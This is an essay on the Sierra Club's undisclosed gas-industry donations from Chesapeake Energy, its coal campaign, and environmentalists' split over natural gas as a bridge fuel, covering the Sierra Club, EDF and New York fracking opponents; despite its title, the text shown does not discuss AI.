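# The Sierra Club's gas-industry donations, the environmental split over natural gas, and the lessons for AI safety advocates

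## What the Sierra Club took from Chesapeake Energy, and how it ended

The Sierra Club is the oldest and largest grassroots environmental organisation in the United States. John Muir founded it in 1892, and by 2007 it had more than 1.3 million members and supporters. A central board and paid staff run the National Club, while volunteers lead its state and regional chapters. Between 2007 and 2010 the National Club accepted about $26 million from people and companies tied to Chesapeake Energy, one of the country's largest natural gas producers, without telling its members or the public who the donor was. The money helped pay for a campaign against coal-fired power plants. In those years the Club's executive director, Carl Pope, publicly recommended gas as a cleaner fuel than coal. In August 2010 his successor, Michael Brune, persuaded the board to stop taking the money, and the public learned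 of the donations in February 2012.

By then, environmentalists were already arguing over whether to support gas. Some considered it harmful but backed it because it would replace coal, which they considered worse, while others wanted to fight both fuels. Coal also helps explain why the Club would want such a donor.

### Coal, gas and the idea of a bridge fuel

McKeown (2007) reported in *The Dirty Truth About Coal*, written for the Sierra Club, that coal plants produced about half of American electricity and almost 40 percent of the country's carbon dioxide pollution. They were also the largest source of sulfur dioxide, which forms soot and acid rain, and the second-largest source of nitrogen oxides, which turn into smog. Mercury from their chimneys ended up in fish, and 47 states and territories had warnings about eating fish from at least some of their waters. In Appalachia, mining companies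 that blasted the tops off mountains to reach coal had buried or polluted more than 1,200 miles of streams.

McKeown was writing for a campaign and chose her numbers to suit it, but the big environmental groups shared her low opinion of coal. In December 2008 five of them, including the Sierra Club, launched a joint advertising effort against the phrase "clean coal". NRDC's *"Reality" Coalition Launches Campaign Debunking "Clean Coal" Myth* (2008), which announced the effort, presented it as settled among experts that coal was the dirtiest fuel in American power generation.

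Coal was urgent because so many new plants were planned. McKeown counted more than 150 proposals. Coal plants tend to stay open for a long time once they are built. One in Virginia that the Club fought for years was 62 years old when its owner agreed to close it. Stopping a proposed plant is far easier than closing an existing one, and in 2007 most of these plants were still only proposals.

Natural gas is mostly methane, a molecule with one carbon atom and four hydrogen atoms, whereas coal is mostly carbon. When gas burns, a good part of the heat comes from hydrogen turning into water, so a given amount of heat comes with a little over half the carbon dioxide that coal would release. Gas also gives off very little soot, sulfur or mercury, and less of the pollution that forms smog. This comparison covers only the burning. Methane that escapes before it reaches the burner is itself a powerful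 greenhouse gas, and the size of those leaks later became one of the main points of dispute. (In 2007 McKeown was counting methane against coal, since coal mines release it too.)

A "bridge fuel" is a fossil fuel that people accept for a limited time because it replaces a dirtier one until clean sources can take over. Around 2007, the phrase meant gas in power plants. TIME's *How the Sierra Club Took Millions From the Natural Gas Industry* gave the reasoning in 2012: wind and solar were still small, and gas was the next best domestic source of electricity while they grew. The article added that this argument had won over many of the major green groups. The term doesn't specify how long the country should rely on gas or who decides when to stop.

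The gas increasingly came from hydraulic fracturing, or fracking. A company drills down to a layer of rock such as shale, often turns the drill to run the well sideways through the layer, and then pumps in millions of gallons of water with sand and chemicals at high pressure. The rock cracks, the sand holds the cracks open, and gas trapped in the rock flows up the well. Fracking gave access to very large amounts of gas, some of it under parts of Pennsylvania and New York where people drew their drinking water from the ground. According to TIME, national environmental leaders had hardly noticed fracking as late as 2009.

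### The campaign against coal

The Club responded to the wave of proposed plants with the campaign now known as Beyond Coal. Sources disagree on when it began. Brune gave the date as 2002 in the Sierra Club's *Clean Energy*, his account of the Chesapeake affair. The Sierra Club Foundation's *Annual Report 2007* gives 2003 and calls it the National Coal Campaign. (The Foundation is a separate charity that raises tax-deductible money, mostly for the Club's work.) Some reference works give 2010.

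The three dates can be reconciled, because the latest probably marks when the campaign got its name, not when the work began. The work started locally, in Illinois, where the family of a car dealer named Chuck Frank gave money to go after violators of the Clean Air Act and to fight permits for new plants. The effort soon needed a full-time director, and the job went to Bruce Nilles, a lawyer who joined the Club's staff in 2002. It then grew into a national campaign. The name Beyond Coal appears in The Sierra Club Foundation's *Partnerships for the Planet*, the annual report for 2009, which came out in 2010. The timing matters for judging the gas money. The campaign was four or five years old and already winning when Chesapeake's first gift arrived, whereas a campaign that began in 2010 would look like something Chesapeake had paid to create.

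The Club fought new coal plants through the permit process. A new plant needs permits for air, water and solid waste, and each application opens a public proceeding. The Club sent an organiser to find neighbours who objected, brought experts to the hearings, lobbied the officials who would decide, and sued where it could. The delays cost developers money and made their bankers nervous. In October 2007 Kansas denied permits for two coal plants because of the carbon dioxide they would emit, which no state had done before, according to The Sierra Club Foundation.

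By the Foundation's count, developers had lost or dropped 65 of 165 proposed plants by the end of 2007, including 31 that year, and 115 by the end of 2009. These figures come from a fundraiser's reports to donors, and they credit the campaign with stopping plants that rising construction costs might have stopped anyway. Still, the campaign was an obvious choice in 2007 for donors who wanted fewer coal plants.

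### "Face It, Coal Is Filthy"

Aubrey McClendon, the chief executive and chairman of Chesapeake Energy, wanted fewer coal plants. By 2008 his Oklahoma City company drilled more than any other in the United States, and a utility that cancelled a coal plant might buy gas instead. McClendon was open about this interest. In *Meet Mr. Gas*, a profile for *Fortune*, he described his new cause as the place where his moral and economic thinking met (Whitford, 2008). Whitford also noted that McClendon was a big supporter of Senator Jim Inhofe, who called global warming a hoax.

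His first public move against coal was clumsy. On 5 February 2007, the main Texas newspapers ran advertisements against TXU, a utility that planned to build 11 coal plants in the state. The advertisements showed sad people with black smudges on their faces. The Texas Clean Sky Coalition sponsored them, and the facts in them came from the website of Environmental Defense, a national group that was fighting TXU.

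Environmental Defense (2007) said in a statement the same day that it was not a member of the coalition and had not known that the ads were coming. "We don't know who they are or where they're from," said its regional director, Jim Marston. He welcomed another loud voice against TXU and found the quotations mostly accurate, but he worried that readers might take the ads for his group's own view, which they misrepresented in one respect. The ads could be read as rejecting all coal, while Environmental Defense supported a newer kind of plant that turns coal into gas before burning it and makes the carbon dioxide easier to capture.

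In March the press traced the campaign to Chesapeake, but it still went national. On 11 April a full-page version ran in *The Wall Street Journal* with the line "Face It. Coal Is Filthy." *TXU and Coal's Future* (2007), a post on the energy blog Energy Outlook, describes seeing the ad there and learning only by following the link that the sponsor was a Texas group with a stake in the TXU fight. The *Clean Sky Coalition Case Study* from OAAA, the outdoor advertising industry's trade group, describes the coalition as an environmental advocacy group.

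Some of the ads went further and claimed that Environmental Defense and the Sierra Club had "joined" the coalition. Both groups denied it, according to PR Watch's *Another Filthy Front Group*, which summarised reporting by the journalist John Fialka. McClendon said the coalition had other members but declined to name them. He defended the ads as an ordinary American effort to gain market share.

The ads infuriated people in coal country and embarrassed other gas producers. Chesapeake had large operations in West Virginia, where coal supplied more than 98 percent of the electricity and many of the jobs. The governor, a friend of McClendon's, said he was disappointed. By the end of April Chesapeake had withdrawn its support for the ads, as Hohmann (2007) reported in *Chesapeake Dropping "Coal Is Filthy" Campaign* for a Charleston newspaper. A company vice president said criticism of coal was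 "no longer a useful message". McClendon was instead setting up a new body in Washington, the American Clean Skies Foundation, to make the positive case for gas.

In the spring of 2007 the Sierra Club denied that it had joined a front group set up by Chesapeake's chairman, and the same year it began taking money from Chesapeake. Neither Brune nor TIME gave the month of the first gift, so it is unclear whether the Club was already receiving money when it issued the denial. The denial could be accurate either way, since taking a company's donation is not the same as joining its coalition. But everyone involved knew from the ads that Chesapeake liked to campaign against coal under other people's names.

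### The gifts

According to Brune, the Club's staff and volunteer leaders made climate change its highest priority in the autumn of 2005. As the coal campaign grew, he says, the board considered the science of the day and concluded that gas, though far from ideal, might be necessary in the transition to clean energy. The first contributions followed in 2007, on the understanding that the Club and Chesapeake shared at least one aim, getting the country off coal.

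TIME reported that the Club took "over $25 million", most of it from McClendon himself, while Brune wrote of more than $26 million from "individuals or subsidiaries" of Chesapeake. The two totals are compatible, and Brune's is the better figure because he had the Club's books. The accounts also describe the donors differently. TIME's suggests mostly personal gifts from McClendon, while Brune's suggests a company giving under several names. How much came from McClendon and how much from the company is not public. Under the Club's later *Principles Policy Gift Acceptance May 2020* (2020), even a gift from a business executive can count as a corporate gift.

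The same document distinguishes two kinds of anonymous gift: those whose donor the Club does not know, because a neutral third party passes the money on, and those whose donor the Club knows but who wants to limit public awareness. Chesapeake's money was of the second kind, since the Club's leaders knew where it came from and its members did not. This was not unusual for the Club, which kept many of its donors' names private. In the Foundation's 2009 report, the highest tier of individual donors, those who had given $1 million or more, has a single entry, "Anonymous Donors", which may or may not include McClendon. Neither Brune nor TIME specified whether the gas money went to the Club directly or through the Foundation. The Foundation's income nearly doubled in the year of the first gifts, from $22.9 million in 2006 to $42.4 million in 2007, but the Foundation attributed the rise in its report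 to donors' growing concern about the climate, and nothing public ties it to Chesapeake.

Pope had run the Club since 1992 and believed in building alliances with people who did not think of themselves as environmentalists. Early in 2008 he told the trade magazine *Oil & Gas Investor* that gas was the best of the fossil fuels. In 2009 he travelled with McClendon to promote gas over coal, and their audiences had no way of knowing that McClendon was giving the Club millions of dollars.

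The $26 million came in over three to four years and, if it arrived evenly, made up roughly 5 to 7 percent of the Club's budget in each year. This estimate rests on one interview remark. Brune later told TIME that a further $30 million, which the Club turned down, would have equalled a quarter of its annual budget, which implies a budget of about $120 million. The Club's tax returns would give a firmer answer, but ProPublica's *Sierra Club*, a page that charts those returns, starts with 2013.

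Five to seven percent of a budget is a lot to get from one source, though an organisation could survive without it. The money was certainly a larger share of the coal campaign's budget, because the campaign was only part of the Club's work. The secret gas money was also twenty times the $1.3 million deal in which the Club agreed in 2008 to endorse a line of Clorox cleaning products, which drew heavy public criticism. In July 2011 Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, pledged $50 million to Beyond Coal under his own name, about twice what Chesapeake had given. According to The Sierra Club Foundation's *Annual Report 2011*, his pledge was enough to expand the campaign from 15 states to 45 and double its staff.

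### The break in 2010

Brune took over as executive director in March 2010, and Pope became chairman. Brune had come from the Rainforest Action Network, a smaller group known for protest and civil disobedience. He learned about the Chesapeake money soon after he arrived. Chapters in the drilling regions were by then complaining loudly about fracking, and Brune thought the gifts put the Club's reputation at risk.

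In August 2010 he sent the board a memo recommending that the Club end its financial ties with Chesapeake at once. In the passage that TIME later published, he objected to the size of the gifts and to their secrecy, which he said had kept the Club from having "an open and candid relationship with our supporters". The board agreed, and in a September 2010 memo its chair, Robin Mann, wrote that the Club would accept no more donations from companies or individuals in the gas industry. Brune described a wider ban, covering all fossil fuel companies and their executives, and said the board rewrote its gift policy to match.

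Mann wrote in her memo that the Club still saw gas as "a flawed but necessary transition fuel". She argued that because the country would go on using gas, the Club had to push for strict regulation of it, and could not do that credibly while relying partly on the industry's money. Brune's later account plays down the Club's continued support for gas. He wrote in 2012 that its view had already changed by the time he took charge, and that the break followed from a growing conflict between its policies and the industry's practices. Mann's version deserves more weight on what the board believed in 2010, because she was writing at the time and Brune was writing in the middle of a scandal. The board gave up the money that year while still seeing gas as a transition fuel.

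The $30 million the Club turned down was a verbal promise, Brune said, and the Club had to cut staff without it. Donations were already hard to find in 2010, and the Foundation had just announced that its climate work would need $400 million to $500 million over the next four to six years. Coal Age, a mining trade magazine, gives the refused amount as $50 million. This is probably a slip, because TIME's article mentions Bloomberg's $50 million a few paragraphs after Chesapeake's $30 million, and the two would be easy to mix up. Brune's figure is the better one to use, though he is also the only source for the promise.

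Chesapeake's spokesman, Jim Gipson, told TIME that the company and the Club had "mutually agreed" in 2010 to stop the funding, but Brune said that the Club had decided alone. The evidence favours Brune. Two internal memos show that the proposal began with him and went through the board, and Chesapeake, which had just promised $30 million more, had no obvious wish to stop giving. The company may have accepted the news gracefully and come to think of that as agreement.

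### The disclosure in 2012

For a year and a half the Club said nothing in public about the gifts or about ending them. TIME broke the story on 2 February 2012, with Brune's cooperation. Brune said he spoke then because he wanted the Club to argue more forcefully for using as little gas as possible, and President Obama had just praised gas drilling in his State of the Union address.

The Club also had a more immediate reason to disclose the donations. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Sierra Club Tells Members We Don't Take Money from Chesapeake Energy* (2012) describes how its reporter, after a tip from an insider, began asking the Club on Monday of that week whether it took money from Chesapeake. The Club said it did not, but when he asked whether it had done so in the past, it didn't answer for two days. On Thursday evening its spokeswoman offered him an interview with Brune and pointed him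 to a story that TIME had just posted. The reporter concluded that the Club had gone to a friendlier outlet once it knew the secret would come out. The timing makes that hard to doubt, but Brune's own explanation could also be true. He may have intended to disclose the donations at some point, and the reporter's questions made him do it that week.

A spokesman for the National Mining Association told Coal Age that Chesapeake had secretly paid for opposition to a fuel "it couldn't beat in the marketplace". Brune expected the news to upset the Club's own members, and admitted to TIME that he had not slept well the night before.

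He used the occasion to announce a harder line on gas. In a post on the Club's blog that day, he wrote that it was time to stop thinking of gas as a "kinder, gentler" energy source. He said that as coal plants closed, the country should "leapfrog over gas whenever possible" to wind, solar and other clean sources. Early in 2012 the Club renamed its campaign for stricter drilling rules from Natural Gas Reform to Beyond Natural Gas.

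## The case for accepting gas as a step away from coal

In 2012 Brune urged the country to leapfrog over gas, giving up a position that several of the largest environmental groups had shared only a few years earlier. In late 2009 Dow Jones reported that the Sierra Club, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) and NRDC had all backed gas as a bridge fuel. Some environmentalists, most prominently Carl Pope, promoted gas because they thought burning more of it was the fastest way to burn less coal. Others accepted gas on conditions. They expected companies to drill for it whatever environmentalists thought, so they set out to measure the damage and push for rules to limit it. EDF became the main example of this approach.

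### Pope's case for promoting gas

Pope explained his reasoning to Oil and Gas Investor early in 2008, while he was in Houston for an industry gathering. McClendon was there too, according to Hart Energy. Pope said Americans threw away most of the energy they paid for, so the first task was to use it better. For the energy they still needed, he ranked fuels by carbon content, since burning carbon causes the pollution. He put renewables first, then gas, oil and coal, and didn't mention leaked methane.

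Pope considered it a subsidy that coal and oil companies could harm their neighbours and the climate without paying for it. He wanted Congress to end this subsidy and restore the tax credits that helped wind and solar compete. Gas would need no special favours under this plan, because it would win customers once coal companies had to pay for the damage they caused.

This is the most persuasive part of Pope's case, but it treats gas too favorably. Burning gas also releases carbon dioxide, so by his own reasoning gas companies should have paid for their damage. Instead he grouped gas with renewables as a fuel harmed by unfair competition. He also wanted states to make sure they had the transmission and transport facilities for "all of our clean fuels", which he said included gas. Someone who sees gas as a lesser evil would be more hesitant about new pipelines, which can last for decades.

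Pope was more careful about supply. He favoured American gas over liquefied gas shipped from places like Indonesia, which he considered inefficient. He supported more drilling at home if companies used new technology in suitable places they had already developed. He attributed the claim that there was plenty of such gas to "people in the natural gas industry". By late 2009 Dow Jones was describing his position more broadly, as support for increased drilling with appropriate safeguards. Companies were by then preparing to drill in upstate New York over the objections of the Club's own chapter.

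Pope also had a political reason for working with the gas industry. When he stepped down in 2011, he told the *Los Angeles Times* that people who agreed with the Sierra Club couldn't save the world because "there aren't enough of them." Coal had powerful allies in Congress, and a movement that wanted to beat it needed powerful allies too. Dow Jones reported that the support of environmental groups had also helped the gas industry win key backers in Congress, where a bipartisan gas caucus formed in 2009.

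Members who lived near the drilling were angry. Pope replied that many who complained were using oil, gas and coal from somewhere else, often with more environmental damage there. He accepted that members in drilling areas, whom he put at 20 percent of the total, would be unhappy. His reply works well against people who are happy to burn gas as long as the wells are in someone else's county, but less well against those who wanted the country to use less gas altogether. It also gave members living next to a well no assurance that anyone would regulate the well.

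### Kennedy and the idle gas plants

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then president of the Waterkeeper Alliance, a network of groups that protect rivers and other waters, made a more specific argument in the *Financial Times* in July 2009. The environmental news site Grist reproduced most of it with comments. Kennedy pointed out that the United States already had more gas capacity than coal capacity (450 gigawatts against 336), but the efficient gas plants ran only 36 percent of the time. He blamed the rules for dispatch, the process of deciding which plants to run at any moment. Regulators generally had utilities run coal first. If they required utilities to run gas first whenever the two competed, he wrote, the country could switch to gas almost overnight.

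Kennedy was referring to about 920 small, old coal plants. They made up 78 percent of the country's coal plants and produced only 21 percent of its electricity, but almost half of the power sector's emissions. He estimated that closing them or running them less would cut carbon dioxide from power plants by 20 percent. That roughly fits his other figures, since replacing their output with gas would eliminate about half of their emissions.

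His plan had a big advantage over building new gas plants to replace coal, because it carried much less risk of what economists call lock-in. A company that has just paid for a new plant wants to run it for decades, even if something better comes along. Running an existing plant for more hours creates much less of that pressure, and its owner can cut the hours again as wind and solar grow. The extra gas would still have to come from new wells.

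Grist liked the plan but doubted it could happen so quickly. Producers would first have to supply the gas. More importantly, utilities ran coal plants first because coal was cheaper, sometimes only slightly, so the simplest fix was a price on carbon. The climate bill then before Congress would have set one, but it failed in the Senate in 2010.

Kennedy acknowledged that shale drilling could do serious harm to water, land and wildlife, but he thought careful regulation could limit the harm, which he said was in any case "dwarfed by the disaster of coal". Two years later, in HuffPost, he called himself "an early optimist" on gas. He wrote that he had supported it on the understanding that companies and regulators would act responsibly, and that "the opposite has happened." He remembered his condition as firmer than it had been. In 2009 he had asked for an immediate switch to gas and had treated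 good regulation as something that could accompany the switch, so when the regulation didn't come, he could only change his mind.

### EDF's conditions

EDF was less enthusiastic about gas to begin with. It had fought the TXU coal plants in Texas under its shorter name, Environmental Defense. It had spent its early years suing polluters, but under its president, Fred Krupp, it had come to prefer working with companies.

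Inside Climate News' *EDF Sparks Mistrust, and Admiration, With Its Methane Research* traces EDF's gas work to a staff meeting Krupp held in September 2010, after the climate bill failed. Some staff wanted EDF to push for a rapid shift from coal to gas alongside renewables. EDF's chief scientist, Steven Hamburg, warned that methane leaks might cancel out the benefit. Krupp started reading about leaks, and in 2011 he joined a federal panel on shale gas that advised the energy secretary, Steven Chu. The panel urged the government to study the leaks, but Krupp found the government too slow and asked Hamburg to set up a project at EDF.

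Krupp liked to say that gas could be good for everyone, but with "a big 'if'". Campos (2012), in *Natural Gas and Transportation*, a slide presentation, quoted him on this and listed five areas that needed action:

- openness about what companies were doing
- rules for building and running wells
- rules for waste and water
- local and regional air quality
- the effects on nearby communities

All five concern how companies produce gas, and none limits how much gas the country should burn or for how long. Krupp did address this in a 2013 speech, which EDF published as *Climate change and natural gas*. He said he knew of no substitute for zero-carbon sources such as wind, solar and energy efficiency.

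The methane project grew to 16 studies and cost $18 million. Inside Climate News reported in *EDF Recruits Sprawling Network to Fund Methane Leaks Research* that two-thirds of the money came from individuals and foundations, and the other $6 million from more than 40 companies, many of them in oil and gas. The companies also let researchers onto their sites, which probably helped more than the money because leaks are hard to measure from off-site.

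A University of Texas team published the first study in September 2013. Nine gas producers paid 90 percent of the cost, and the researchers chose wells from lists the companies provided. They found total emissions from production about 10 percent below the government's estimate. Gas trade groups celebrated, but Krupp concluded that the stages with low emissions were the ones new federal rules had just begun to cover.

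Phil Radford of Greenpeace complained that the industry had influenced where and when researchers took measurements. The complaint was fair, because companies that volunteer for a study of their leaks may well leak less than those that don't. EDF also paid for studies that measured methane from the air over whole regions, which captured emissions from every company, including those that had refused to take part. Inside Climate News interviewed 15 methane researchers about the project. None thought the industry was manipulating the results, but eight had concerns about transparency or quality. EDF had made nearly everyone sign agreements not to discuss findings before publication, so the scientists couldn't get early criticism from colleagues.

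The best evidence that the industry's money didn't determine EDF's conclusions is that EDF became more cautious about gas. In 2012 Mark Brownstein, who led its gas work, wrote that on balance replacing coal with gas could benefit the environment. Two years later, after one of the studies found high leak rates in Colorado, EDF referred only to the "potential" climate benefits of gas. Unlike the Sierra Club, EDF also disclosed who was paying, naming all nine companies when it announced the first study (EDF 2013).

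EDF also worked on regulation. In August 2012 the foundation of Michael Bloomberg, who was also funding Beyond Coal, gave it $6 million over three years to seek stronger rules in 14 states with 85 percent of the country's unconventional gas reserves, according to *Environmental Defense Fund Announces Key Grant from Bloomberg Philanthropies* (2012). In 2013 Colorado's governor asked EDF and three of the state's biggest oil and gas companies to advise him on new rules, and for almost a year no other environmental group took part. The resulting rules were the first in the nation to limit methane from drilling sites, and they required companies to monitor for leaks and fix them within 15 days.

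### The Center for Sustainable Shale Development

EDF went further in March 2013, when it helped found the Center for Sustainable Shale Development in Pittsburgh. Water Technology's *Diverse stakeholders align to establish shale development certification standards* lists 11 founding participants. Four were gas producers (Chevron, CONSOL Energy, EQT and Shell), two were foundations, and five were environmental groups, including the Clean Air Task Force and PennFuture. Krupp joined the board.

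Companies drilling in Appalachia could apply to the Center for certification, and an outside auditor would check their operations against 15 standards. GASP, a local clean-air group that helped write the standards, compared certification to the LEED label for green buildings. Under the standards, for example, companies had to recycle at least 90 percent of the water that came back up the well and could burn off gas at a well for no more than 14 days over its lifetime, according to Scientific American's *Shale gas certification goes online in Appalachia*.

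More than 70 groups and activists signed a protest letter to Krupp, according to Common Dreams (2013). The letter, which Earthworks published as *A joint letter castigating EDF for supporting the Center for Sustainable Shale Development*, objected to the word "sustainable" and to several of the standards. For example, the Center let companies store wastewater in double-lined open pits, although closed tanks would have been safer, and let them withhold the names of some chemicals as trade secrets. The signatories also argued against relying on voluntary standards, because laws would apply to bad companies as well as good ones.

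EDF agreed that laws were needed. In *What LEED Did for Buildings, This Could do for Shale Gas Production*, Watson wrote on EDF's behalf that the Center was no substitute for regulation. Krupp had warned at the launch that many companies were drilling for shale gas.

The signatories turned out to be right about who would join. Chevron earned the first certificate in September 2014, and Shell, CONSOL and EQT followed. All four had helped to found the Center. No other company was certified, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Center for Responsible Shale Development has NOT Folded Its Tent* (2018). PennFuture gave up its partnership in 2014, and by about 2018 only three of the five environmental groups remained, including EDF. The Center changed "Sustainable" to "Responsible" in its name, and its director left in April 2018. Marcellus Drilling News reported that the Center had closed, then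 printed a correction after Chevron insisted that the Center was still planning its future. The Center held a conference on gas in a low-carbon energy system at Carnegie Mellon University in January 2020. It is unclear what happened to the Center after that.

### Whether EDF made drilling respectable

EDF's critics thought it was helping the gas industry expand. A 2012 essay on Common Dreams accused EDF of promoting "regulation that is so weak even the gas industry can live with it" in states where residents had built strong movements against fracking. Sandra Steingraber, a biologist and activist in New York, told Inside Climate News that EDF was trying to "put filters on cigarettes", which made smoking seem safer while people kept smoking.

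Statements by EDF and its partners give this charge some support. Krupp (2011), in *The Smart Path for the Shale Gas Revolution*, wrote that the gas industry had "a credibility problem" and discussed how to restore trust. An executive at the American Gas Association said her group had joined the methane studies because the data would have "an immense amount of credibility". The industry wanted the public to trust it, and EDF could help. EDF would say it was offering a trade in which companies earned trust by accepting rules and letting others check their leaks. Whether it was a good trade depends on how strict the rules were.

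EDF mainly answered that a ban was unrealistic. Kirkland (2012), in *'Big Green' groups walk a tightrope between anti-frackers, regulators*, reported EDF's argument that producers used fracking in nearly all their onshore drilling in the United States, so banning it would stop most of the country's oil and gas production. Bruce Baizel of Earthworks, which had published the letter against the Center, similarly told Inside Climate News that bans were rare compared with the number of places where companies were drilling, and that people living near the wells were getting sick in the meantime.

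This answer is convincing for Texas or Colorado, where there were already thousands of wells and no prospect of closing them. It is much weaker for New York, where large-scale shale drilling hadn't begun and 39 communities had already banned it by 2012. In such a place, respectable rules could allow drilling to start. EDF made much the same argument in both kinds of place, and I think its critics had the stronger case in New York. Brownstein conceded to Kirkland that people calling for bans were helping to bring about stronger regulation.

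### What has to be true

Pope and EDF both supported gas as a lesser evil because they expected it to displace coal, which was more harmful. For gas to be worth supporting on those grounds, four things had to be true.

The first is that gas replaces coal rather than wind, solar or energy savings. Suppose that gas power emits half as much carbon dioxide as coal power, and wind power emits none. Replacing a unit of coal power with gas then cuts emissions by the same amount that replacing a unit of wind power with gas raises them. Gas therefore lowers emissions overall only if more than half of it replaces coal, and any leaks would raise that threshold.

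Leaks also have to stay low, since enough escaping methane would wipe out gas's advantage over coal. EDF set a target of keeping methane emissions to 1 percent or less, according to its *FAQ About the University of Texas Methane Study*.

Regulation has to come early enough to prevent harm, because rules adopted after the drilling boom do little for people whose water or air has already been polluted.

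Finally, gas can serve as a bridge away from coal only if its use is temporary. A gas plant that replaces coal for 15 years and then gives way to solar is very different from one still running in 2060. Pope gave no end date in his 2008 interview, and the five areas in Campos's slides did not include one.

EDF's work on leaks and regulation depended less on these assumptions than Pope's promotion of gas did, because reducing leaks would help even if gas were no better than coal. But it also assumed that EDF's involvement didn't lead to more drilling. And EDF had much less influence over what gas replaced, or when the country would stop using it, than over leaks and regulation.

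### Where the defenders of gas stand now

Pope eventually changed his position. He and Bloomberg later worked on the Beyond Carbon campaign, and the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University interviewed him about why they now wanted to eliminate gas along with other fossil fuels. He may have changed his mind about using gas as a bridge fuel, or he may have decided that the country no longer needed one.

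Some people still defend gas as a useful bridge away from coal. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Gas Bridge Revisited*, which responded to a large study of methane leaks in 2024, argues that even leaky gas is better than coal over the long run, because methane breaks down in the atmosphere much faster than carbon dioxide. The think tank also accepts that the bridge "has to end at some point".

EDF's position in January 2026 was close to this, with more emphasis on the alternatives. Brownstein called gas "clearly preferable to coal" in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's podcast interview *Why a New Gas Power Boom Is Putting Methane Emissions Back in the Spotlight*, but said that renewable power was usually cheaper and cleaner than both. Renewables compared much less favourably when Pope went to Houston. Brownstein warned against simply relying more heavily on gas, at a time when the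 United States could add about 100 gigawatts of gas plants in five years, nearly three times as much as in the previous five.

Brownstein said that the Trump administration had suspended the federal methane rules that EDF had spent years working for, and was putting obstacles in the way of wind and solar. State rules seemed to be working better. Measurements from EDF's own satellite, MethaneSAT, showed that producers in eastern New Mexico, which regulates methane, emitted less than half as much as those in West Texas, which doesn't. Brownstein said that the companies and the geology were otherwise similar, so the comparison is fairly good evidence that rules make a difference. EDF lost the satellite in July 2025 after about 18 months of operation.

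Voluntary promises had produced less. EDF, the International Energy Agency and the United Nations Environment Programme had scored 116 oil and gas companies on 25 measures of how they handled methane. Seventy of the companies had targets consistent with near-zero emissions by 2030, but only about a quarter reported their emissions reasonably well, and a similar share had reasonably good plans for cutting them. The average score was nine out of 25. The big international companies did best, but they account for only about a quarter of American oil and gas production. Most of the rest comes from smaller independent producers, and Brownstein said many of them were indifferent to the environment or opposed to regulation on principle.

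## The case for opposing gas as well as coal

EDF hoped that good rules would make drilling tolerable. Volunteers in the Sierra Club's Atlantic Chapter, in New York, decided that their state should keep the gas industry out. The Club's national leaders resisted them for years, but by 2015 the Club opposed fracking everywhere.

Opponents of gas made several arguments, which people often conflated. Some were about the families living next to wells, and others were about the climate. One applied even if producing and transporting the gas harmed nobody.

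### The Atlantic Chapter's resolution

In *Fracking*, an article for the chapter's members, Burger described how the fight began. Gas companies had been quietly signing leases with landowners near the Pennsylvania border. In 2008, Governor David Paterson received a bill that would have let them drill under a 1992 environmental review, which didn't consider modern high-volume fracking. The chapter asked Paterson to order a new review. He did, and it delayed drilling for years.

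On 17 October 2009 the chapter's executive committee went further and asked the legislature to ban wells that combined horizontal drilling with fracking. The resolution, which the Sierra Club has posted beside its current national policy, contains four reasons:

- Toxic chemicals, including natural ones from deep underground, would contaminate water, soil and air.
- This damage would hurt property values, tourism, farming, forestry and wineries.
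- Repairing roads and treating water would cost far more than local communities gained.
- Nobody had yet proved that shale gas was any better for the climate than coal, once its whole life cycle was counted.

The claim about public costs is the weakest of these, because the committee gave no figures for either side of the comparison. The climate claim is more careful, since the committee said only that supporters of gas hadn't shown it to be better than coal, not that it was worse.

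Burger, who co-chaired the chapter's Gas Drilling Task Force, wrote in 2012 that the chapter had also concluded by then that no amount of regulation could remove the threat, and that even safe fracking would be "a big distraction" from efficiency and renewables. Neither point is in the resolution, but they explain why the chapter wanted a ban and not just stricter rules. According to Burger, the national Club replied that the resolution conflicted with its policy and told members not to discuss it publicly.

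### Living beside the wells

Sandra Steingraber, the biologist who compared EDF's work to putting filters on cigarettes, wrote the best-known account of what residents feared. *Sierra* magazine had once called her "the new Rachel Carson". In March 2012, a month after the Club disclosed the Chesapeake money, she gave the title back in an open letter, which Common Dreams published.

Steingraber lived above the Marcellus Shale, the gas-bearing rock under much of Pennsylvania and southern New York, in a county where gas companies had leased 40 percent of the land. Her neighbours feared losing their water and their mortgages, and they feared trucks hauling drilling waste on icy back roads. They were using up their holidays to attend hearings and rallies. She wrote that compressor stations across the border in Pennsylvania roared all day and night, and that the wind carried benzene and diesel exhaust.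 She said of fracking, "There is no right way to do it." She accused the Club of giving the industry political cover and told it to compensate people who had lost their drinking water.

The letter is better evidence of what people feared than of how often wells caused harm, since Steingraber gave no rates for the nosebleeds and rashes she mentioned. But some of the harm she described was already happening, as people in New York were losing time and sleep over wells that nobody had drilled yet.

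The filmmaker Josh Fox brought such stories to a much larger audience with his documentary *Gasland*. In *A Fracking Mess*, Rynn (2011) recalled its most famous images, which showed people near drilling sites setting their tap water on fire. Methane seeps into some water wells naturally, so a burning tap doesn't prove that a gas company is to blame. Rynn also mentioned a new study that had found large amounts of gas in drinking water near fracking sites, while the industry's defenders insisted that fracking chemicals had never reached a water supply. Both claims could be true, because gas can escape through a badly sealed well near the surface even if the chemicals stay in the shale far below.

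Bill McKibben, a writer and climate campaigner, drew on the film *Gasland* when he reviewed it with two books on fracking in March 2012. John Hanger, who had recently run Pennsylvania's environmental agency, complained in *McKibben Gets Fracking Facts Wrong In New York Review Of Books* (2012) that McKibben had taken most of his facts from the film and from a *New York Times* series that the newspaper's public editor had twice criticised. Hanger knew the subject well from running the agency, but he was also defending a state whose regulation he had overseen.

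### Whether rules could make fracking safe

The Club adopted a policy on fracking in 2009. According to Baer (2012), the chapter's delegate to the council that advises the national board, the Club opposed projects that posed "unacceptable toxic risks" or endangered water supplies, and otherwise supported better regulation. Under the policy, chapters could oppose individual fracking projects but not fracking across a whole state. Baer pointed out that companies wanted to drill 80,000 wells in New York, far too many for volunteers to fight one at a time.

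He also thought the policy ignored the Club's own precautionary principle, which requires the people proposing a risky activity to show that it is harmless. The 2009 policy instead required a chapter to have a reason to oppose each project, which favored the driller when the evidence was poor.

Some opponents argued only that the existing rules were bad. In July 2012 the Club's president, Allison Chin, told a rally that no state had adequate protections and that states enforced their rules poorly. Her remarks appear on the Sierra Club campaign page *Dirty, dangerous, and run amok*. They support better rules, or a moratorium until better rules exist. The Atlantic Chapter made the stronger claim that no rules would be enough.

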